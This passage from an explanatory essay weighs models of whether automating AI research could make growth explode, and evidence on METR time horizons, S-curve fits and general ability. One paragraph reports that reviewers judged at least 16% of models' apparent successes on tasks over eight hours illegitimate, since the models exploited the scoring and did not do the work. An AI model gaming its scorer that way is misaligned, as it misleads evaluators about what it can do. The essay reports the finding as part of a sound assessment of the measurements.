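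Improving only coverage fails for a different reason. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computers to do the work of 1,000 more. If AI can do half of the tasks, the company produces as much as about 430 researchers would, because AI adds plenty of labour to that half and none to the rest. At 90% coverage, it produces as much as almost 1,100 would. Further gains in coverage can't raise the figure above 1,100, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding any labour. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of constant size can't sustain exponential growth, let alone acceleration.

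Tadepalli therefore calculates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns are the r of the growth equation, measured for the supply of AI labour. Capability returns are the number of times the bottleneck limit doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, and the lower one determines how strongly growth eventually accelerates.

In this model, people always do some of the research, but growth can still explode if their share shrinks fast enough. An explosion requires that no fixed share of the work stays out of AI's reach. With σ at 0.61, output would level off at about 2,200 times L if 5% of the work always stayed out of reach. That would still allow a great deal of acceleration before the limit mattered.

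### How secure the two estimates are

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 for efficiency returns is the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92) divided by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies (0.86). These are continuous annual rates, so efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year and staff by a factor of about 2.4.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the fall in computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware. By this measure, efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year. The other estimates cover language-model training, image recognition, and algorithmic improvements whose benefits don't depend on scale. Those last improvements raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold in total from 2012 to 2023.

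The result is close to the threshold partly because of these weights. The first estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the slowest alone about 0.1. Leaving out the slowest and keeping the relative weights of the others would give 1.26.

Tadepalli puts capability returns at 3.45. He starts from METR's 131-day doubling time for time horizons and counts only the 46% of that growth he attributes to software, because he wants to know what would happen without more computing power. He then converts capability into coverage using the Pareto formula, with k at 1.31. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the share of work that only people can do by about 2.5 and raises the bottleneck limit about 11-fold.

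The capability condition could fail even though capability returns are estimated at 3.45. These returns are proportional to k, which could be far below the estimated 1.31 because the task data include so few very long tasks. With σ at 0.61, capability returns fall below 1 if k is less than about 0.38. The GDPval tasks implied a k of 0.34, which would give capability returns of about 0.9. GDPval covers many occupations rather than AI research, so this doesn't establish that the condition fails, but it does make failure plausible.

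The value of σ is also uncertain. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated it for AI research tasks. His figure of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation, which draws on studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. If σ were 0.3, k would have to exceed about 0.68 for capability returns to be above 1.

### What 49% means

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with six inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, so he considers efficiency the more likely obstacle to an explosion.

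The 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions, given ranges meant to span the published estimates, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Giving more weight to the faster estimates of efficiency would raise that share, even with no new evidence about AI. The data are also noisy and cover different periods. The staff figures are mostly from late 2022 onward, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

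The simulations also cover only the ranges he chose. Learning k exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but he allowed no value below 0.52. If he had included values near zero, k would have mattered more and fewer simulations would have ended in an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle therefore depends on a fairly optimistic range for k.

The simulations also leave out the computing power for experiments, and this omission could matter a great deal. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu of how easily research labour and this computing power can replace each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would make the two good substitutes, but about zero when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. If the second estimate is right, an explosion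 is less likely than the simulations suggest.

Two other omissions have the opposite effect. An AI with better research judgement than any person might avoid many useless experiments, but the model counts this only as greater efficiency at one task, choosing what to try. The model also excludes full automation, which would remove the bottleneck and leave only the efficiency condition. Tadepalli notes that some experts expect AI research to be close to fully automated within a few years.

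### When agents run out of easy improvements

Tadepalli assumes that research always needs every kind of task, so AI labour remains useful as long as there are people to do the rest. But AI can find some improvements without human help, and these may run out.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but they pick slowly. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples remaining is

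s e^(−ux − vz) + (1 − s) e^(−ux)

Here s is the share within the agents' reach, x is spending on people, z is spending on agents, and u and v are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples, and a dollar spent on agents picks low apples ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. Let one unit of spending be a researcher's monthly pay, with u = 0.1 and v = 1. An agent working alone picks most of the low apples within three units and then almost nothing, because it cannot reach the other 40%. People working alone need about nine units to overtake it.

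The best plan is to pay for agents until another dollar would do as much good if spent on people. In this example, that happens after about 2.6 units, when the agent has picked 93% of the apples it can reach. People would have needed about eight months to make the same progress. If the company spends another 2.6 units on the same agent, it gains only what people would achieve in one more month.

People then resume work on the high apples. In the model, they find about a tenth of what remains each month, the same share as before the agent arrived. The agent has moved progress forward by several months without making later progress faster. A new AI model with a longer reach brings another jump, so progress could look smooth if new models arrive often. Cunningham and Shetty also point out that human discoveries can create new openings for agents, and that AI helps people work faster. Their equation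 leaves out both effects.

### Evidence from algorithms that people had already tuned

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives some idea of what agents can add. Since May 2024, participants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average cut of about 4% per record. AI systems are credited with helping on four recent records. One AI contribution replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another merged two operations and saved about 0.9%. By comparison, Muon, a training method that people developed during the contest in October 2024, saved 21%.

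This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Muon came early, when there was much more time left to save. But people were still contributing original ideas in January 2026, including a new version of the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training of a similar small model. Over about two days, it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the model himself. Many were small adjustments to numerical settings, and he said the work was not yet novel research.

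Both cases fit the claim that agents can improve on expert work by finding shallow improvements, but neither tests the claim that agents then stall. To test that directly, researchers could run the same agent again on its own improved code and compare the further gains with what people achieve from the same starting point.

The mathematician Terence Tao has described something closer to a stall. AI helped solve about fifty of the problems Paul Erdős posed, leaving around six hundred, and Tao said people were then making progress on only one or two. He suggested that the next big advance in models might solve a few more. This matches the predicted jumps and pauses, but it is one person's account of a different field.

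Cunningham and Shetty give two figures, about a week and around a month of professional work, for how far agents could advance a well-tuned algorithm in March 2026. They call their reading of the evidence very loose, so neither figure should count as a measurement. AI companies have also released stronger models since then.

### When the gains sustain themselves

Agents that work on AI research can find improvements that extend the reach of the next generation. For these gains to sustain themselves, according to Cunningham and Shetty, each doubling of the time horizon must lead to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach and how much each one extends that reach.

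As in other feedback loops, the gains die out if each is smaller than the last and grow if each is larger. The pattern can change along the way, because many discoveries may be within AI's reach at some stages and few at others. Gains could therefore sustain themselves for several generations and then stop, or fade now and start again after people make a deeper discovery.

Cunningham and Shetty describe this version of the model as a proof of concept and don't estimate how the apples are distributed. Their conclusions differ from Tadepalli's because they assume that agents can make improvements on their own until none are left within reach, whereas Tadepalli assumes that people and AI contribute different parts of the same work. He also points out that they treat AI labour as abundant, so efficiency has no role in their model. Real research includes both kinds of work. An agent can adjust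 numerical settings by itself, but a new architecture may need a person to propose it, agents to write the code, and a large experiment to test it.

### Weak links across the economy

Computing power has grown far faster than the productivity of the people who use it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's explanation that production has weak links. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although most of its other parts worked.

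Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy, with σ set at 0.3. They first suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks were all the work that software does now, about 2% of the American economy, output would rise by less than 1%. If they were cognitive work that earns a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth.

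These results are small partly because the calculation keeps workers on their current tasks. If s is the automated tasks' share of costs, the formula multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With s at 90% and σ at 0.3, output rises about 2.7-fold. The bottleneck formula gives a 27-fold rise because it lets people move to the remaining tasks. The smaller figure better fits the first months after a sudden change, and the larger one better fits a company or economy that has had time to reorganise.

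Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. For private business, they put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They infer that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

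Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the later growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have disappeared. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more tasks. This supports Tadepalli's claim that efficiency alone is not enough, but the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

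In the model of the future economy, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The number Φ measures the strength of this whole loop, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | about 10% a year by 2040 |
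| Long-run result | steady growth of 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. The final row assumes that people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to a low rate in both scenarios. In the slower one, the 3% minimum makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so no one could tell from several decades of growth data whether people will always have some tasks to do.

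### Whether weak links or slow automation hold back growth

Forecasters disagree about why growth in these results is so much slower than many AI researchers expect. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap mainly to economists' belief in weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor emphasizes timing more, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Bayesian Investor quotes 13% for their fastest scenario instead of 10%, and Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

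Timing explains more of the difference between Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios. Both use a σ of 0.3, but growth explodes in only one, because machines improve faster in it. The timing in both scenarios also differs from Tadepalli's. At first, the share of tasks that people do shrinks by 1.7% a year in the slower scenario and by 4% in the faster one. Tadepalli's central figures imply that people's share of AI research tasks shrinks by about 69% a year.

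Both rates could be right, since Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated once firms have switched to machines, whereas Tadepalli counts it as soon as AI can do it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, but adoption elsewhere can take years. It would therefore be a mistake to apply Tadepalli's rate to the whole economy, or to use 70 years of American business to predict how fast a software company can automate its own research.

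The choice of σ still matters. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (growth of human productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / economic growth

The slower scenario uses 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%, which give a Φ of about 1. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 and the other numbers unchanged, Φ would be about 1.6, enough for an explosion. A full recalculation would also change some of the other numbers, so this is only a rough comparison. But it means historical data can't establish whether growth will explode unless economists also know how well abundant machine work makes up for scarce human work.

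In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) identifies three features that determine how much AI speeds up research in any field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The same AI model could therefore speed up cancer research and software design by very different amounts.

### Feedback between different kinds of research

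Progress in one field can also make up for diminishing returns in another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this technological feedback with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 7% improvement in software and a 4% improvement in chips, and a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 7% improvement in chips and a 4% improvement in software. On its own feedback alone, either field would slow down, because each gain would be only 70% of the one before. But when both fields improve by 10%, each then improves by a further 11%, so the gains grow with each round. An estimate of r for software alone could therefore be below 1 even though the combined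 system accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

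Tadepalli is more cautious partly because he holds both computers and human labour fixed. He reasons that a software explosion would happen too quickly for new chips to contribute much. If it took several years, the assumption of fixed computers would be harder to defend, because AI companies would have time to build data centres and buy better chips.

Jones and Tonetti include feedback from economic output to research, so its absence can't explain why their forecast is slower than Davidson and colleagues'. The more important difference is that Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes full automation of software research, while Jones and Tonetti project automation across much wider sectors from its history. Growth could still be rapid at first if people had to do a small part of software research. If that part were always 1% and σ were 0.3, AI could raise research output up to 720-fold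 before reaching the limit.

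## Whether AI progress since 2019 fits an exponential or an S-curve

METR's time horizons are the longest record of AI ability on a scale with no maximum. The record begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. People who expect AI to level off have fitted curves to this data, and so have people who don't.

### How METR measures a horizon and fits a trend

METR gives each task to skilled people and to AI models, with the same instructions and usually an automatic scorer. Each model attempts each task about six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

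p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.83, the value implied by GPT-5's results, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about 76% of one-hour tasks and 24% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The 50% chance of success near the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

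METR plots the logarithm of the horizon h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and METR (2026) gives estimates from both versions. The table adds two later models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR made a correction in March that lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January figures predate that correction.

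| Model | Release | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
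| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | | 16 hours or more |

The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of doubling time makes a big difference to the forecast. If the horizon starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, a year later it reaches 3.6 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 6.9 hours with 131 days, and 17 hours with 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 12 hours.

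Part of the speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. But the old suite also shows faster growth in later years. A single logistic curve can't produce this pattern, because its percentage growth only falls over time. Fitting an S-curve therefore requires either ignoring the early models or combining several curves, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani tried both.

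### A fitted S-curve and its ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the old-suite horizons of 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

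The curve's ceiling follows from the date of its inflection point, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling there. The nearest models before and after that date were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109 minutes. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes on that date, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes.

In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had already published a horizon above the ceiling: 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one model didn't rule out the ceiling. The next models are much harder to reconcile with it, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than three times the ceiling and Claude Mythos Preview's was nearly five times. The change of suite can't explain this, because even if the ceiling rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be only about five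 hours.

Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless puts their paper at the top of a list of S-curves announced too early, ahead of the solar projections. That is harsh given their purpose, but they also claimed that the data showed the inflection point had already passed, and results from the next few models contradicted that claim.

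METR rejects logistic fits because its data show no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The paper illustrates this problem, since adding one more model could have moved its ceiling by hours.

### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

Ge and colleagues reported that their logistic curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. This means the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes (the square root of 27) and the exponential by about 18.

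The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 176 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160. The first estimate is wrong by a factor of two and the second by only 10%, but the squared errors are 16 and 256, so the second counts sixteen times as much. If we square the differences between logarithms instead, the first error counts about fifty times as much as the second.

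A curve fitted to horizons in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models. It can miss GPT-2's horizon, which was a few seconds, by a factor of a hundred with almost no effect on its total error. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so it was bound to do worse when errors were measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

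Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty is proportional to the estimate. The new-suite interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from roughly half the estimate to a little over twice it. But logarithms give a model from 2019 as much weight as the latest one, so years of steady growth could hide a recent slowdown. The best check is to use logarithms and include only recent models.

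On that check, Ge and colleagues had some reason for suspicion. The five models in their data from February to November 2025 had horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. A straight line of about 13 minutes a month fits these slightly better than an exponential with the same end points. Extended to February 2026, the line reaches 3.4 hours and the exponential 4. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about three times either figure, so the apparent slowdown of 2025 poorly predicted even the next three months.

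### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a better explanation behind it. They divide an AI model's ability into base ability, which comes mainly from more data and larger networks, and reasoning ability, which comes from training the model to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. The two abilities multiply:

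h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each ability follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, the bracketed term equals 1. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

They support this with a theorem about k logistic curves multiplied together, with inflection points spaced α apart, where α is at least 2. Before the first inflection point, the product grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. After the last, it levels off. In between, it is roughly

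f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential growth that continues, with a shrinking base, until the final inflection point. The formula implies a growth rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. Suppose three technologies each double every year until they flatten. Their product rises eightfold a year while all three are growing, fourfold after one flattens, and twofold after the second does.

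A product of this kind slows down from its first inflection point onward, but METR's series sped up. The fitted model can produce this acceleration because its bracket includes a 1 that the theorem leaves out. With the 1, a technology has no effect until it starts to work, so its arrival can speed up overall growth. The theorem can't explain the acceleration because it treats a technology that nobody has invented yet as already growing at full speed from a tiny value.

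In the two-part model, as in the envelope of successive technologies, growth continues if another advance as important as reasoning arrives in time, and stops if none does. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show which is more likely, and METR's chart can't show it.

The model's numerical forecasts have held up less well than its reasoning. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of about six hours by July 2026. The two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until then, so Claude Mythos Preview had probably exceeded the model's forecast before the predicted plateau. A version with a higher plateau could still fit the data.

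### Horizons above 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relies on estimated lengths for 26 of them.

A small change in results can also change a long horizon a great deal. If a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and b is 0.83, its horizon is about 42 hours. A change of five percentage points, which is one or two tasks out of 31, would lower the horizon to 30 hours or raise it to 65.

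According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, because models had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Removing such runs lowers the time horizons of the best models.

The horizon has no maximum in principle, but any real suite has a longest task, so a flattening of the old series between 16 and 30 hours would have been poor evidence of a plateau in ability. In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work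 required judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

This counts against a general plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a program can check. Developers can train a model on such work by rewarding correct answers automatically. This training is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, so the exponential may hold only for work that a program can check.

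### Whether human time is a good scale

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption with two alternatives, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The first replaces the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. The second also gives each task its own hidden difficulty and allows related tasks to have similar difficulties.

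The second alternative also accounts for repeated attempts at a task usually ending the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Running a model six times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on six tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by withholding groups of related tasks and predicting which of those tasks each AI model would solve. Both alternatives beat the straight-line method on all twelve accuracy measures, but most margins for individual AI models were too small to be certain.

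Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same distance. The new estimates differ most from METR's for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth.

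Their result means that a future bend in the curve could come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than a change in how fast the models improve. If ability rises steadily but tasks of two days to two weeks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were, the horizon would leap from days to weeks with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rose steeply after two days, the horizon would nearly stop growing while the models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the present pattern will continue for longer tasks.

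They also doubt that the chart measures what its label suggests. Their second method scores each AI model's general ability without reference to hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved estimates of the horizons do. METR may in effect be measuring general ability and labelling the axis in hours. If so, steady growth in that ability and exponential growth in hours describe the same progress, and whether AI is growing exponentially depends on the scale used.

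In other fields, the time a task takes humans may be a worse measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which it poorly predicted AI's success at understanding video, and later research with a similar result for a wide range of office tasks.

### Bounded tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on a fixed test have to level off, just as coverage does, even if ability keeps improving. Combining many tests is one way around this, because the harder ones can still measure progress after scores on the easier ones level off.

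The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that took different tests using item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, assuming that the score rises along a logistic curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model B scores 99%. On a harder test, B scores 30% and model C scores 70%. If both tests are equally sensitive to ability, B's estimated ability is 2.4 units above A's, and C's is 1.7 units above B's. The easy test alone could hardly have separated B from C, since C would have scored about 99.8% on it.

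The index can rise without limit, but it has its own assumptions. It uses a single number to describe a model that may be excellent at algebra and poor at planning. That number depends on which tests Epoch AI includes and on the logistic formula, which matters most when test scores are near 0% or 100%, where a few faulty questions can change the estimate. The index also lacks a natural unit like an hour of human work, which has meaning outside the test.

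Index points correspond roughly to horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. By this rule, an index that rises by a steady 15 points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four months. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and people who cite it as evidence against exponential growth are mistaken.

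This rule also lets forecasters estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's version of the index, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate depends on the rule holding for tasks longer than those used to derive it, which Nguyen and Fithian advise against assuming.

### Signs of acceleration and their limits

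Epoch AI found that progress recently sped up on three of the measures it examined, but warns that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

METR found a larger change when it assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had gained points on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

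Outsiders can't check that explanation. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano which suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. These inputs include more than training compute, so the two findings can be partly compatible.

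The evidence for acceleration also depends on counting models that the public can't use. The blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the released models alone are compatible with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. One jump is weak evidence for a lasting change in the growth rate, but it is still very different from the levelling-off expected on an S-curve past its inflection point.

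The best evidence for slower growth comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. According to Naam, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons derived from the index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. At OpenAI, the horizon on real work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend.

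A large gap is not surprising, because METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project, and METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones. A growing gap would slow the growth at work, while a constant gap would only delay it, like Windows on Theory's constant factor for messiness. OpenAI's figures cover only a few months, and researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

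### How long a poorly understood trend should last

Forecasters who can't explain a trend still need some estimate of when it will end. Astral Codex Ten recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, which assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in its first half, and so that it will continue for at least as long as it already has.

More generally, if a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

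t / (t + s)

The remaining time then follows a Pareto-type distribution with a tail index of 1. The essay dates the present trend in AI from 2019, so t is 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least another two years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is about 22%. The median remaining time is seven years. Astral Codex Ten also calls seven years the average, but the average is infinite when the tail index is 1.

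The essay admits uncertainty about what a Pareto distribution means for AI. A Pareto index of 2 would square the fraction, raising the 22% to 40% and cutting the median to just under three years.

The starting date matters even more. Astral Codex Ten says that a trend's age should be counted from its last change. METR's doubling time has been much shorter since 2024 than over the whole period. If this counts as a change, the current trend is only about two years old, and Lindy's law gives a 50% chance that it ends within the next two years. The law doesn't predict what comes next, which could be a return to the older, slower exponential or a further acceleration.

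We also know more about AI than Lindy's law takes into account. Much of the progress has come from computing power, whose growth has foreseeable limits. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. Seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500. A company that now spends $10 billion a year would be spending $95 trillion, most of the output of the world economy. Lindy's law gives the trend in ability even odds of lasting those seven years, but spending can't keep growing at anything like this rate for that long.

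Astral Codex Ten accepts that people who understand the inputs should model them, and says that forecasters who do so expect scaling to continue at its present pace for a few more years. It offers the rule to people who distrust those models, arguing that they can't treat AI as a mystery and also be confident that the trend is about to stop.

A limit on compute would not necessarily put a ceiling on ability, however, because software could still improve. If software accounted for half of the growth in time horizons and kept improving at the same pace after compute stopped growing, the doubling time would go from 131 days to 262. Growth would probably be slower than that, since some algorithms yield their full benefit only with more compute. In the first year or two of the slowdown, METR's chart would bend in much the same way whether the horizon was approaching a ceiling or had settled into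 a slower exponential.

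## How broad a range of work one AI system now handles

AI models' time horizon on software could double every few months while the models remained of little use to a nurse or an architect. If Hanson is right that broad ability consists of a great many separate parts, models should often improve at some kinds of work but not at others. Researchers have looked for this pattern in test scores, time horizons for different fields and samples of paid work.

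### One factor behind many test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI) usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

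Principal component analysis measures this agreement by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum, the first component, accounts for about half of the variation, and all its large weights are positive. The second component accounts for much less and is hard to distinguish from chance. Models score highly on it if they are good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

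Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger general factor, which explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Psychologists usually find that it explains 40% to 60% in people. But five popular benchmarks are a narrow sample of abilities, and the general factor also reflects the passage of time.

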